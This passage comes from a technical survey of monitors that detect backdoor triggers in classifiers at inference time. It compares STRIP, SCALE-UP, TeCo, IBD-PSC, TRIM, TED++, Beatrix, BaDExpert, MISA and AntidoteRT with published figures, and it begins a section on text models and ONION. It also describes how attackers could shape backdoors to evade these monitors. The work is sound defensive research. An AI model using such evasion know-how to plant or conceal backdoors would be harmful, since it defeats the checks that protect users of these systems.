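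Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on five combinations of trigger and image set, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each combination and making 100 blends of each image. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP detected every triggered image in four of the combinations. It missed 1.85% of the MNIST digits with the white square, although the paper's summary gives an overall figure below 1%. STRIP also worked on a faint trigger and a large one. When the trigger was 90% transparent, it missed 0.1% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

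A hundred extra runs per input is a lot of computation, but ten were enough for a network that classifies traffic signs. Checking an image then took 6.1 milliseconds on top of the 4.6 that the classifier needed. All these networks were small (the largest had about 308,000 parameters), and the triggers worked on pictures of every class.

### SCALE-UP: multiply the pixel values

Blending works only if the trigger survives having another picture laid over it. A warp, or a pattern computed for one particular image, often does not. SCALE-UP therefore adds nothing foreign. Earlier research had found that making a trigger's pixels brighter does not weaken the attack and may strengthen it. Since the defender does not know where the trigger is, SCALE-UP multiplies every pixel value in the picture, by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cuts off values above the maximum. Its score is the share of the five copies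 that keep the original label:

$$\text{SPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbf{1}[C(n\cdot x)=C(x)]$$

*C* is the classifier's answer and *S* the set of multipliers. If four copies keep their label, the score is 0.8. A high score is suspicious, because clean pictures tend to lose their label as they get brighter.

SCALE-UP needs only the predicted label, not the probabilities that STRIP uses, so it can monitor a service that hides its confidence scores. The classifier does six times the work, but *SCALE-UP* measured a slowdown of only about 5% because the five copies can run in one batch with the original.

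The paper also gives a mathematical argument for the effect, but the argument uses a simpler model to approximate the network and holds in the limit where the training set contains as many poisoned images as clean ones. Attackers usually poison 10% or less, so the main evidence for SCALE-UP is experimental.

*IBD-PSC* shows how the upper limit on pixel values causes both missed triggers and false alarms. Suppose 0 is black, 1 is white, and the trigger is a white square on a grey background with a value of 0.4. Multiplying the pixel values by 3 turns the background white too, so the square vanishes and the monitor misses the trigger. The copies of a clean picture made up only of black and white are identical to the original, so the picture gets a score of 1 and causes a false alarm.

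Some classes are also more stable than others. If the owner has clean images of each class (the tests used 100), SCALE-UP can adjust the score for the average and spread of scores in the predicted class. This raised the average AUROC over six attacks on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933.

### TeCo: compare many kinds of damage

STRIP and SCALE-UP flag inputs whose predictions change too little when the input is altered. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead uses differences in stability across types of corruption. It reports that backdoored networks recognise clean images about equally well under most types of corruption, while a trigger may still work under one type and fail under another.

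The monitor TeCo applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, at five severity levels. For each corruption, it records the severity at which the label first changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers. With four corruptions, a clean image's label might first change at severities 3, 4, 3 and 4, for a standard deviation of 0.5. A triggered image might give 1, 6, 6 and 2, for a standard deviation of 2.3.

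TeCo needs between 15 and 75 extra runs because it stops increasing a corruption's severity once the label changes. The mildest severity is often enough. On CIFAR-10, varying the maximum severity from 1 to 5 barely affected the AUROC for a convolutional network, so 15 runs did about as well as 75.

Like SCALE-UP, TeCo uses only the classifier's predicted labels. It can work without clean data, but the user then has to guess the threshold. With the threshold fixed at 1 for every network and attack, TeCo's accuracy averaged about 79%. For the convolutional network on Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), accuracy was only 65%, even though the average AUROC for that network was 0.969. The score ranked the images almost perfectly, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Clean images would help to set it, but TeCo was designed to work without them.

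### IBD-PSC: scale the network instead of the picture

A network's parameters have no upper limit like that of pixels, so IBD-PSC leaves the picture alone and amplifies those. It uses the batch-normalisation layers, which standardise the values they receive and then multiply them by a learned number γ and add another, β:

$$b=\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here *a* is the incoming value, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of such values, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. IBD-PSC makes several copies of the network. In the first copy, it multiplies γ and β by a factor such as 1.5 in the last few layers, and each further copy extends this change to earlier layers. The score is the average probability that these copies give to the original network's answer. If three copies give 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the score is 0.98, which suggests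 a trigger. If they give 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10, the score is 0.43.

According to a theorem in *IBD-PSC*, which assumes that a network's features follow a mixture of normal distributions, large enough features push a backdoored network towards the target label for any input. Clean images from classes other than the target therefore lose their original label, while triggered images keep the target label they already have. The theorem also implies that clean images of the target class keep their label, so false alarms should be most common in that class.

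The owner needs access to the network's weights, so this method can't be used on a service that returns only answers. The owner also needs a few clean images to decide how many layers to amplify. The network must contain batch-normalisation layers, which standard vision transformers lack.

### Two comparisons from 2023

*SCALE-UP* and Liu and colleagues each compared their own monitor with STRIP and with a detector that looks for traces of a trigger in an image's frequencies. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10, with SCALE-UP in the version that needs no clean images:

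| Attack | STRIP, SCALE-UP's test | Frequency, SCALE-UP's test | SCALE-UP | STRIP, TeCo's test | Frequency, TeCo's test | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.989 | 0.891 | 0.971 | 0.790 | 0.989 | 0.911 |
| Blended pattern | – | – | – | 0.726 | 0.966 | 0.935 |
| Input-aware pattern | – | – | – | 0.283 | 1.000 | 0.905 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.475 | 0.461 | 0.918 | 0.395 | 0.566 | 0.915 |
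| Invisible, image-specific (ISSBA) | 0.498 | 0.497 | 0.945 | 0.364 | 0.896 | 0.868 |

Both new monitors do well on every row where they appear, but STRIP does badly on the triggers that were new at the time. Its AUROC of 0.283 means triggered images mostly had higher entropy than clean ones, the reverse of the pattern STRIP relies on.

The same detector can perform very differently in the two tests. STRIP has an AUROC of 0.989 for a patch in one and 0.790 in the other, and the frequency detector ranges from 0.497 to 0.896 on the invisible trigger. Training and network design evidently have a large effect on the results. In TeCo's test on larger photographs, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.421 for the input-aware pattern with a convolutional network and 0.944 with a transformer. This table is therefore not a sound basis for ranking SCALE-UP against TeCo.

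Each comparison also comes from a paper that introduced one of the monitors being compared. Even in its own paper, SCALE-UP did not have the best result in every case. On a clean-label attack with a pattern over the whole image, its AUROC was 0.816, below the 0.869 of ShrinkPad, which only shrinks the image and pads the border.

### Cutting out the decisive region

Another group of monitors tries to locate the trigger. SentiNet, from 2018, finds the part of the picture that contributed most to the classifier's answer, cuts it out and pastes it onto clean images. If the classifier then gives many of those images the same label, the pasted part is probably a trigger. Februus, from 2020, instead covers that part of the picture, paints in plausible content and classifies the repaired picture. This allows the system to give an answer rather than withhold one, as it would have to with only a detector.

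SentiNet and Februus both need access to the network's internals to find the suspected trigger region. SentiNet also needs clean images to paste that region onto, and Februus needs a second network, trained on clean images, to fill in the region once it is removed. Liu and colleagues list SentiNet as unsuited to invisible or image-specific triggers, and Gao and colleagues add that large triggers can evade it.

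Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, describe a version that needs only the classifier's labels. Their monitor is called TRIM, and it works as follows:

1. A general-purpose segmentation network, Segment Anything, divides the picture into regions. TRIM ignores regions that cover more than a quarter of the picture, because these are probably the main object or the background.
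2. A separate small network computes features for each remaining region. If they closely match those of a region that TRIM has already judged, it reuses the earlier verdict.
3. TRIM paints over each of the other regions in turn and asks the classifier for a new label. For small pictures it fills the gap from neighbouring pixels, and for large ones it uses the image generator Stable Diffusion.
4. If the label changes, TRIM flags the region. It then paints over all the flagged regions at once and passes on the classifier's answer for the repaired picture.

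In one example, a backdoored network labels a photograph of a cassette player with a yellow square in the corner as "tench", a kind of fish. Painting over the square changes the label to "cassette player", but painting over the player's door, a computer mouse or a sheet of paper leaves the label unchanged.

TRIM treats a changed label as the warning sign, whereas STRIP and SCALE-UP look for a label that stays the same, because TRIM is meant to remove the trigger and the other two are meant to leave it in place. But erasing a small part of a clean picture can also change its label, and TRIM guards against this mainly by limiting the size of the region.

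### What TRIM achieved

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested TRIM on ten-class sets of small and large photographs. Accuracy refers to clean images, and all figures are percentages:

| Attack | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets), CIFAR-10 | 97.2 → 3.3 | 91.3 → 87.2 | – |
| Blended, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 → 6.1 | 91.0 → 87.9 | – |
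| Simulated physical patch, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 → 4.7 | 93.7 → 84.5 | – |
| Clean-label, CIFAR-10 | 99.0 → 1.2 | 92.0 → 82.5 | – |
| Changing trigger, CIFAR-10 | 93.5 → 3.6 | 91.4 → 87.0 | – |
| Two triggers at once, CIFAR-10 | 91.6 → 3.5 | 89.7 → 84.1 | 5.2 |
| Trigger in several pieces, CIFAR-10 | 88.2 → 2.0 | 86.5 → 84.6 | 2.9 |
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | 98.1 → 16.3 | 90.6 → 86.0 | 5.1 |
| Natural-looking object, ImageNet-10 | 91.6 → 5.1 | 84.2 → 78.7 | 6.2 |

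The paper gives no detection rates, but the table sets a lower limit on them. TRIM can stop an attack only on an image that it has altered, so it must have flagged at least 94% of the images with a simple patch and 82% of those with an input-aware trigger. The paper does report a "detection accuracy" of about 80% to 94% for the physical patch, but doesn't define the term. This is very unlikely to be the detection rate, because if TRIM had missed 20% of triggered images, far more attacks would have succeeded than the 4% to 5% that did.

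The same reasoning casts doubt on the false-alarm rates. A clean image can lose its correct label only if TRIM has altered it. Accuracy fell by 9.5 percentage points in the clean-label test, so TRIM must have raised false alarms on at least 9.5% of the clean images, well above the highest published rate of 6.2%. In the test with two triggers, the published accuracy loss of 5.6 points is slightly more than the published false-alarm rate of 5.2% allows.

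TRIM is also sensitive to its settings. In a test with a physical patch on ImageNet-10, raising the share of candidate regions that TRIM selects for repair from 15% to 35% lowered accuracy on clean images from 78.5% to 62.0%. With the share at 35%, looser matching of regions to earlier verdicts lowered accuracy further, to 24.9%.

The tests cover less than the title suggests. Most of the main results use triggers of 3 × 3 pixels. The largest patches with a stated size are 7 × 7 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 × 24 on ImageNet-10, both under 5% of the picture. None of the tests used a warp, and TRIM probably couldn't handle one, because a warp has no region to paint over.

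These tests compared TRIM with ShrinkPad, ZIP (which purifies the whole picture) and FLARE, which its paper's title describes as a method for cleaning datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 4% with TRIM, 9% with ShrinkPad, 35% with ZIP and 19% with FLARE, and the other three lost more accuracy than TRIM. The tests did not include STRIP, SCALE-UP, TeCo, IBD-PSC or SampDetox, a 2024 method that also tries to restore the right answer by perturbing the picture.

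### What each monitor costs

| Monitor | Needs from the classifier | Clean images | Extra runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Probabilities | To blend and to set the threshold | 100, sometimes 10 |
| SCALE-UP | Label | Optional | 5 |
| TeCo | Label | None, with a guessed threshold | 15 to 75 |
| IBD-PSC | Weights | A few | One per amplified copy |
| SentiNet | Internals | To paste regions onto | One per clean image used |
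| Februus | Internals | To train the painting network | One on the repaired picture |
| TRIM | Label | None | About 4 (CIFAR-10) or 52 (ImageNet-10), plus one on the repaired picture |

TRIM's extra runs take less time than its repainting of image regions. On a fast graphics card, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 0.53 seconds to divide a large picture into regions and 5.87 seconds for each use of Stable Diffusion. With 52 regions, that would come to about five minutes per picture, yet they also report a total painting time of about 7 seconds and do not explain the difference. Reusing verdicts reduces the amount of painting. After 1,000 pictures, only 28% of the regions on ImageNet-10 still needed it, which would leave about 14 regions per picture, or 85 seconds at the measured speed. Simpler tools cut the time to 0.02 seconds for the division into regions and 0.02 seconds for each repair,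 presumably with rougher results on large photographs. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do not call the Stable Diffusion version real-time.

### Triggers that do not survive, and clean inputs that do

Altering an input can disable the trigger it is meant to reveal, which may be why STRIP is weak against triggers that work only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 backdoor that made a classifier label pictures from seven classes as "horse". It worked on 98% of triggered pictures from those classes, but on only 20% of ships and 12% of trucks. Blending a triggered cat with a ship presumably weakens the trigger, because the result is no longer clearly a cat. The entropies of clean and triggered pictures still differed overall, but they overlapped too much for a threshold based on clean pictures alone. Gao and colleagues left this kind of trigger to future work.

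A weak backdoor causes a milder version of the problem. When the attacker poisoned only 0.4% of the training images, the network gave the target label to fewer than 70% of triggered images. *SCALE-UP* reports an AUROC above 0.95 for the images on which the attack worked, but only above 0.8 for all images with the trigger. In the other images, the trigger failed to produce the target label, so missing them does no immediate harm. Anyone comparing detection rates needs to check whether they include such images.

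TeCo can also miss triggers that survive every alteration. A triggered picture that keeps its label under all 15 corruptions gets a 6 for each, so the standard deviation is 0, the least suspicious score possible. STRIP would probably catch it. Conversely, a pale but clean photograph that withstands noise and blur but loses its label at the slightest loss of contrast gets a high TeCo score and might cause a false alarm, although STRIP would not flag it based on its blends. Running both monitors could therefore catch more triggers, but it would also produce more false alarms.

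Natural backdoors, which nobody planted, make stable triggers harder to distinguish from stable clean inputs, because their triggers consist of features that clean images also contain. An attacker who knows which alteration a monitor applies can create the same difficulty deliberately, by training the backdoor so that the alteration affects predictions on triggered images as it would on clean ones.

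## Do triggered inputs leave a mark inside the network?

A monitor can also look for triggers without altering anything, by reading the values that the layers compute. This works if a triggered input produces different values on its way to the target label than clean inputs of that class do, as is the case with many known triggers. In a 2025 test on small colour photographs, TED++, which follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer, had an average AUROC of 0.967 over nine attacks and needed only five clean images per class. But a monitor does not always find a difference in the values it checks. In a 2020 test, two checks on the features together missed 79% of the pictures whose trigger was a photographic filter.

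### Where the assumption comes from

Suppose a yellow square on a stop sign makes a network label it a speed-limit sign. The network uses the number and red ring to label a clean speed-limit sign, but it gives the stop sign the same label because of the square. Its early layers still respond to the stop sign's octagonal shape and letters, so the two images should produce different features at some layer even though they get the same label.

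Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, base their monitor on the inconsistency between an input's features and its predicted label. Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, split the backdoor into two parts. The layers that extract features learn to respond to the trigger, and later layers learn to turn that response into the target label.

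Researchers first used this idea in 2018 to clean training data. Activation clustering groups the images in each class by their last-layer features, and a separate group may consist of poisoned images. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and treats the images furthest out along it as suspect. Both methods compare many images at once, including a good number of poisoned ones, whereas a monitor has to judge the first triggered input that arrives. Ma and colleagues make this objection to SCAn, a later method of the same family. SCAn needs roughly 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more, and by then an attacker could have passed a face-recognition lock dozens of times.

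### Detectors built for adversarial examples

Xiang and colleagues saw no obvious way to use detectors of adversarial examples against backdoors. In the same year, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried four such detectors in *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*, and most of the results were good.

Kernel density estimation, which SelfChecker also uses, raises an alarm if few clean images with the same predicted label have last-layer features close to those of the new input. Local intrinsic dimensionality uses the distances *r*₁ to *r*ₖ from the new input to its *k* nearest clean neighbours with the same label:

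$$\text{LID}(x)=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

If the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the value is 1.7. If they are at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 12.5. The neighbours of an input outside the group are all about equally far away, so a high value is suspicious.

The activation-space method predicts a label from the features at each layer and checks whether the label changes from one layer to the next. If clean inputs change label between two layers with probability *p*, a change there adds ln *p* to the score and no change adds ln(1 − *p*). When *p* = 0.02, a change adds −3.91 and no change adds −0.02, so a single unusual change can be enough to raise an alarm.

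Model mutation makes 100 copies of the network and adds random noise to the weights of each copy's last layers. A little noise changes the label of many adversarial examples, because they lie close to the boundary between two classes. Triggered inputs keep their label even when the noise is strong enough to change most clean predictions, so Jin and colleagues detected them by increasing the noise and flagging inputs whose label stayed the same.

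These are the AUROCs for separating triggered from clean inputs:

| Images and trigger | Model mutation | Activation space | Kernel density | Local dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white square | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Traffic signs, white square | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Faces, coloured square | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Faces, watermark over the whole picture | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
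| Faces, input-specific pattern | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Kernel density almost always separates inputs with small-square triggers from clean ones but does badly on the watermark trigger. The activation-space method is the most consistent of the four, which suggests that an input's path through the layers is more informative than its final position. It is also fairly fast: on the face network, where a prediction took 7 to 8 milliseconds, it added about 50 milliseconds, compared with over 430 for model mutation.

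Two other detectors of adversarial examples failed on triggered inputs. One adds noise to the input and takes the most common label, and the other smooths the input and checks whether the confidence changes. Both flag inputs whose predictions are unstable, but predictions on triggered inputs are unusually stable.

### TED: following the neighbours

Topological evolution dynamics (TED), published by Mo and colleagues in 2024, also compares layers, but it records how close the input is to its predicted class instead of predicting a label at every layer. At each layer, TED sorts the clean reference inputs by their distance from the new input and notes the position of the first one that belongs to the predicted class. *TED-LaST* (2025) writes the result for a network with *N* layers as a list:

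$$\text{TED}(x)=[K_1(x),K_2(x),\dots,K_N(x)]$$

With 50 reference images, two pictures that a network labels "dog" might give these lists (the numbers are invented):

| Picture | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat with trigger | 4 | 12 | 9 | 1 |

Suppose a backdoored classifier labels both a clean picture of a dog and a triggered picture of a cat as "dog". At the last layer, both pictures have a dog as their nearest neighbour, but in the middle layers the cat's neighbours are mostly animals other than dogs. Each picture therefore produces a different list of neighbours across the layers. An outlier detector trained on the lists from clean inputs flags the cat's list.

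An ordinary error could produce a similar list. SelfChecker checks for misclassifications by looking for this kind of conflict between the inner layers and the final answer, so an alarm from TED doesn't necessarily mean that someone has attacked the classifier.

### What TED++ adds

TED records the positions of reference images in a sorted list, not their distances. Even when a triggered picture's features lie far from all 50 reference images, one of them is still the nearest, and if that one is a dog, TED records a perfect 1. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *TED++* that this happens often. In the network they examined, the features of triggered pictures drifted away from those of clean pictures in the middle layers and came back towards the end. During much of the drift, the nearest reference image still belonged to the target class.

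TED++ therefore sets a limit on distance at each layer. It takes the nearest reference image of the predicted class and measures how far that image lies from the closest half of its own class. The largest of these distances is the radius of a "tube" around the class. If the radius is 5 and the new input lies 9 away from its nearest dog, the input is outside the tube, and TED++ replaces its position with the worst possible one, here 50. (Le and colleagues also give a formula for the radius that differs slightly from this description. With two reference images per class, the formula would make the radius zero.)

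To judge the whole list *R*, TED++ finds the few directions, the columns of *U*, in which the lists of clean inputs mostly vary. It rebuilds the new list from those directions alone and measures the error:

$$e(x)=\lVert R(x)-UU^\top R(x)\rVert_2^2$$

A large error means that the positions change from layer to layer unlike those of clean inputs. TED++ raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold set on the reference images.

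Le and colleagues tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10. TED and TED++ had five clean images per class, or 50 in all. These are the AUROCs:

| Trigger | STRIP | IBD-PSC | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.641 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| Blended pattern | 0.739 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.921 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.456 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.917 |
| Trojan | 0.712 | 0.965 | 0.629 | 0.942 |
| Input-aware pattern | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.815 | 0.999 |
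| Works on chosen source classes (TaCT) | 0.460 | 0.834 | 0.686 | 1.000 |
| Chosen source classes and changing pattern (SSDT) | 0.492 | 0.485 | 0.925 | 0.998 |
| Patch built to evade detectors (Ada-Patch) | 0.821 | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.996 |
| Blend built to evade detectors (Ada-Blend) | 0.910 | 0.859 | 0.623 | 0.931 |
| Average | 0.691 | 0.888 | 0.830 | 0.967 |

TED++ has the best average score, but IBD-PSC, which amplifies the network's parameters, beat it on five of the nine attacks, mostly by a little. TED++ comes out ahead on average because IBD-PSC does badly on triggers that work only on certain source classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, IBD-PSC also won on three of the four attacks but scored only 0.335 on SSDT, against 0.792 for TED++. Someone who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect would do better with TED++.

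The differences of a few hundredths may be chance. Before rounding, all the CIFAR-10 values for TED and TED++ are multiples of 0.0004, as they would be with 50 clean and 50 triggered test images, which form 2,500 pairs. TED also scored lower on the warp with 20 reference images per class (0.866) than with five (0.965), although more data should help.

Scarce data has a clearer effect on the averages. When the number of clean images per class fell from 20 to two, the minimum for TED++, the average on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.870 to 0.692 for TED and from 0.992 to 0.946 for TED++. On traffic signs, the TED++ average fell further, from 0.980 to 0.878. If the reference set has no images for the predicted class, TED++ uses the most probable class that the set does cover. Leaving 40% of the CIFAR-10 classes out of the reference set lowered the TED++ average from 0.967 to 0.880.

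### Beatrix: relations between features

A trigger can leave each feature at a normal strength and still produce an abnormal combination. Beatrix, the monitor of Ma and colleagues, looks at pairs. Within a layer, each channel of the network computes one feature at many positions in the picture. Beatrix multiplies the values of two channels position by position and adds up the products:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k a_{ik}a_{jk}$$

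Suppose the first channel has the values 1, 0, 2 and 0 at four positions. If the second has 1, 0, 1 and 0, the two respond in the same places and *G* is 3. If the second instead has 0, 1, 0 and 1, *G* is 0 but the second channel's average is unchanged, so a monitor that uses only averages cannot distinguish the two cases.

Beatrix computes these sums for all pairs of channels, and again after raising the values to higher powers, which gives strong responses more weight. It learns the typical sums for each class from a small clean reference set and flags inputs whose sums deviate too far from those of their predicted class.

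Ma and colleagues designed Beatrix to detect triggers that differ from picture to picture. Similar earlier detectors assumed that features follow a bell curve, or that triggered and clean inputs have different average features. When triggers vary, the averages are less informative, and about 60% of the features failed a statistical test for a bell curve. Beatrix achieved an F1 score of 91.1% on such triggers, against 36.9% for the best earlier method. That comparison dates from 2022, before TED and IBD-PSC were published.

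### BaDExpert: a copy that keeps only the backdoor

In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) separate the two routes by damaging the one used for clean images. They copy the suspect network and briefly train the copy on a small set of clean images, each deliberately mislabelled as the next class. The copy soon gets clean images wrong but still gives triggered ones the target label, presumably because the new training images contain no trigger and so don't correct the response to it.

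The monitor then compares the copy's label with the original's. Agreement is the warning sign, unlike in a vote among ordinary classifiers. The copy no longer recognises cats, so if both networks label a picture "dog", the label probably comes from the backdoor.

In practice the copy keeps some of its normal ability, so Xie and colleagues add a second copy, trained further on clean images with correct labels. This tends to weaken the backdoor. For the original answer *ŷ*, the score is a ratio of two confidences:

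$$\text{Score}(x)=\frac{\text{confidence of the correctly trained copy in } \hat y}{\text{confidence of the wrongly trained copy in } \hat y}$$

The score is one confidence divided by another. A triggered picture might score 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and a clean one 0.96/0.04, or 24, so a low score raises an alarm. If both confidences were accurate probabilities, no other test could catch more triggers at the same false-alarm rate, but confidences are seldom that accurate.

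On CIFAR-10, BaDExpert detected a trigger that warps the image with an AUROC of 0.997, catching over 97% of triggered images with fewer than 1% false alarms. It makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like, which helps against a warp. It needs the network's weights and a clean set to train on, and it has to run two extra networks for every input.

### MISA: which features drove the decision?

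Saliency maps were little help in finding errors on chest radiographs, but they are better suited to finding triggers. On a triggered input, the map should attribute the target label mostly to a few pixels that have nothing to do with the object.

MISA, the monitor of Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, works in three stages:

1. It computes an attribution map, which gives each pixel a share of the credit for the predicted label, relative to a baseline such as a black picture.
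2. A one-class support vector machine, a program that draws a boundary around normal examples, checks whether the map looks like those of clean images.
3. If the map falls outside the boundary, MISA keeps the pixels whose credit is more than two standard deviations above the average and pastes them onto 100 clean images of other classes. It raises an alarm if at least half of them change to the suspect label.

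The third stage resembles SentiNet, which cuts out the decisive region of a picture. MISA also repeats the procedure on the values of the inner layers, which greatly improves detection of some triggers. With the input pixels alone, it caught 0.3% of pictures that carried an Instagram filter as a trigger and none with a faint, smooth pattern. With the inner layers, it caught 94% and 99%, respectively. The results depend on which layer is used. On 23 traffic-sign networks, MISA caught 99% of the triggered images using the twelfth layer and almost none using the twentieth.

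Kiourti and colleagues tested MISA on 409 backdoored networks that they had trained on four sets of small images. It caught 97% of triggers with a fixed pattern and position, with a false-alarm rate of 15.5%, and 98.7% of triggers that varied, with a false-alarm rate of 13.8%. For fixed triggers, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.5% on MNIST to 27.7% on Fashion-MNIST. The boundary is so tight that on its own it flags about 70% of clean images, so most of the precision comes from the pasting stage. MISA took between 93 and 290 milliseconds per image, about 91 times as long as the classifier.

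In a side experiment that bears on this assumption, they drew the boundary around raw last-layer features instead of attribution maps. The monitor flagged 63% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 98% of clean ones, so it was more likely to flag a clean image than a triggered one. Yet kernel density on last-layer features had worked well for Jin and colleagues, probably because they compared each input only with clean inputs of its predicted class, whereas a single boundary has to enclose every class. For example, a stop sign with a sticker that is classified as a speed-limit sign stands out among clean speed-limit signs, but not among images of all classes.

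### AntidoteRT: neuron rules and a repair

*AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) is meant for a tester who has already noticed odd failures, collected some triggered inputs, and knows their true labels. It adapts Prophecy, which learns rules about neuron values, to separate right from wrong predictions of each label. The label with the best-supported rule for wrong predictions is probably the attacker's target, and the rules for that label become the monitor.

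The repair also uses the rules. For all the known failures that satisfy a rule, AntidoteRT averages the heatmaps of the pixels that mattered. It subtracts the average heatmap for correct predictions, after scaling both so that their values sum to 1:

$$\Delta=H_{\text{wrong}}-H_{\text{correct}}$$

The pixels with the highest values of Δ are probably the trigger. When a new input satisfies the rule, AntidoteRT blacks out those pixels and runs the classifier again.

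For MNIST, Usman and colleagues learned the rules once from 1,250 triggered images and once from 50, together with 5,000 clean ones, and they used the same proportions for the other sets. The trigger was a white square in the corner, and all figures are percentages:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, many known triggers | 86.5 | 83.1 | 95.4 |
| Triggered inputs with the right label after repair | 85.8 | 62.3 | 93.5 |
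| False-alarm rate | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Detection rate, few known triggers | 54.2 | 75.8 | 91.8 |
| Triggered inputs with the right label after repair | 31.0 | 47.8 | 70.6 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, AntidoteRT's false-alarm rates are far below MISA's, but AntidoteRT has examples of the trigger to learn from. Checking and repairing an input adds about 0.07 seconds. The CIFAR-10 repair is better than it looks, because that network classifies only 82% of clean images correctly.

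The repair depends on the trigger staying in one place, since each rule comes with a fixed set of pixels to black out. When the trigger gave the whole picture the look of a sunset, AntidoteRT still detected 88.3% of triggered images, but blacking out pixels gave the right label for only 4.6%. Usman and colleagues then trained a second set of rules to guess the true label directly, which raised the share labelled correctly to 20.6%. Picking one of the nine other labels at random for each detected image would have given about 10%.

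### When the route looks normal

Fu and colleagues tested the assumption in a way that shows which part of it fails. They trained two checks on clean data. The first is a novelty check on the size of the feature vector, measured in three ways. The second is a new classifier that learns to label clean images from the suspect network's own features, and a disagreement with the original answer raises an alarm. These are the percentages of triggered inputs that the checks missed in four of their eleven networks:

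| Trigger | Novelty check | Second classifier | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square, traffic signs | 99.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Moving square, traffic signs | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Square and circle together, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 94.3 | 0.1 |
| Photographic filter, traffic signs | 98.1 | 80.8 | 78.9 |

The second classifier never saw a triggered image in training. If it also gives a triggered picture the target label, the picture's features must resemble those of the target class. That is what happened with the square and circle, but those features were abnormally large or small, so the novelty check caught them. With the filter, most pictures had features that resembled the target class and were also of normal size. (The attack itself failed on about 10% of these pictures, which accounts for only a small part of the misses.)

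The filter may still have left traces that neither check could detect. Both read the features at a single point in the network, whereas MISA later caught 94% of Instagram filters by going through the layers. Le and colleagues argue that most layers separate triggered from clean inputs and that nobody has yet built an attack without such a difference. Their argument rests on known attacks, and only proofs about undetectable triggers can establish whether every attack must leave a difference. Natural backdoors are the most doubtful case, because the network learned their triggers from clean images, and clean inputs may reach the target label in the same way.

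Detection also tends to fall when the attacker knows how the detector works.

The assumption can fail in the other direction too, because clean inputs may take unusual routes. Suppose nearly all the dogs in a training set stand on grass, and a few look out of car windows. In the early layers, the nearest neighbours of a dog in a car will probably be cars, and five reference images of dogs are unlikely to include one like it. TED++ could then flag a correct prediction on a clean image. None of these studies measured false alarms for rare subgroups, so this is inferred from how the monitors work. But MISA raised an alarm on 14.7% of clean images in networks that had no backdoor, where an attacker could not have caused the unusual routes, and it did so about as often in backdoored networks.

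## Do these methods work on text classifiers and language models?

A monitor can find triggers in text by deleting or adding words, and it can examine a language model's internal layers much as it does an image network's. In 2021 tests on text classifiers, adding one specially prepared word exposed almost every triggered input at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Monitors that compare internal features do well when the trigger is a fixed string, but in a 2026 test with a trigger that depended on the meaning of the text, three of four did little or no better than chance. A scanner that Microsoft published in 2026 looks for triggers in the model itself and does not check inputs.

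### What changes when the input is text

A text classifier splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. A monitor can average the pixels of two photographs but can't average two words, so it usually alters a text by deleting, inserting or replacing whole words. One such change can reverse the meaning or remove the trigger. The text version of STRIP makes copies of the input and replaces a share of the words in each. If the trigger is a single word and STRIP replaces half of the words, about half of the copies no longer contain the trigger.

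A monitor can delete a trigger that is a rare string, such as "cf", but not one that is a writing style or grammatical structure, because these have no particular place in the text.

Developers turn BERT, a language model from 2018, into a classifier by adding an output layer with one logit per class, so the usual confidence scores apply. A newer language model can instead classify a text by following an instruction such as "answer positive or negative" and writing the label. For each token it writes, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 32,000 entries.

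### ONION: delete the odd word

A trigger such as "cf" makes a sentence less natural, and Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, use a second language model, GPT-2, to find it. They measure perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probabilities to the words of a text:

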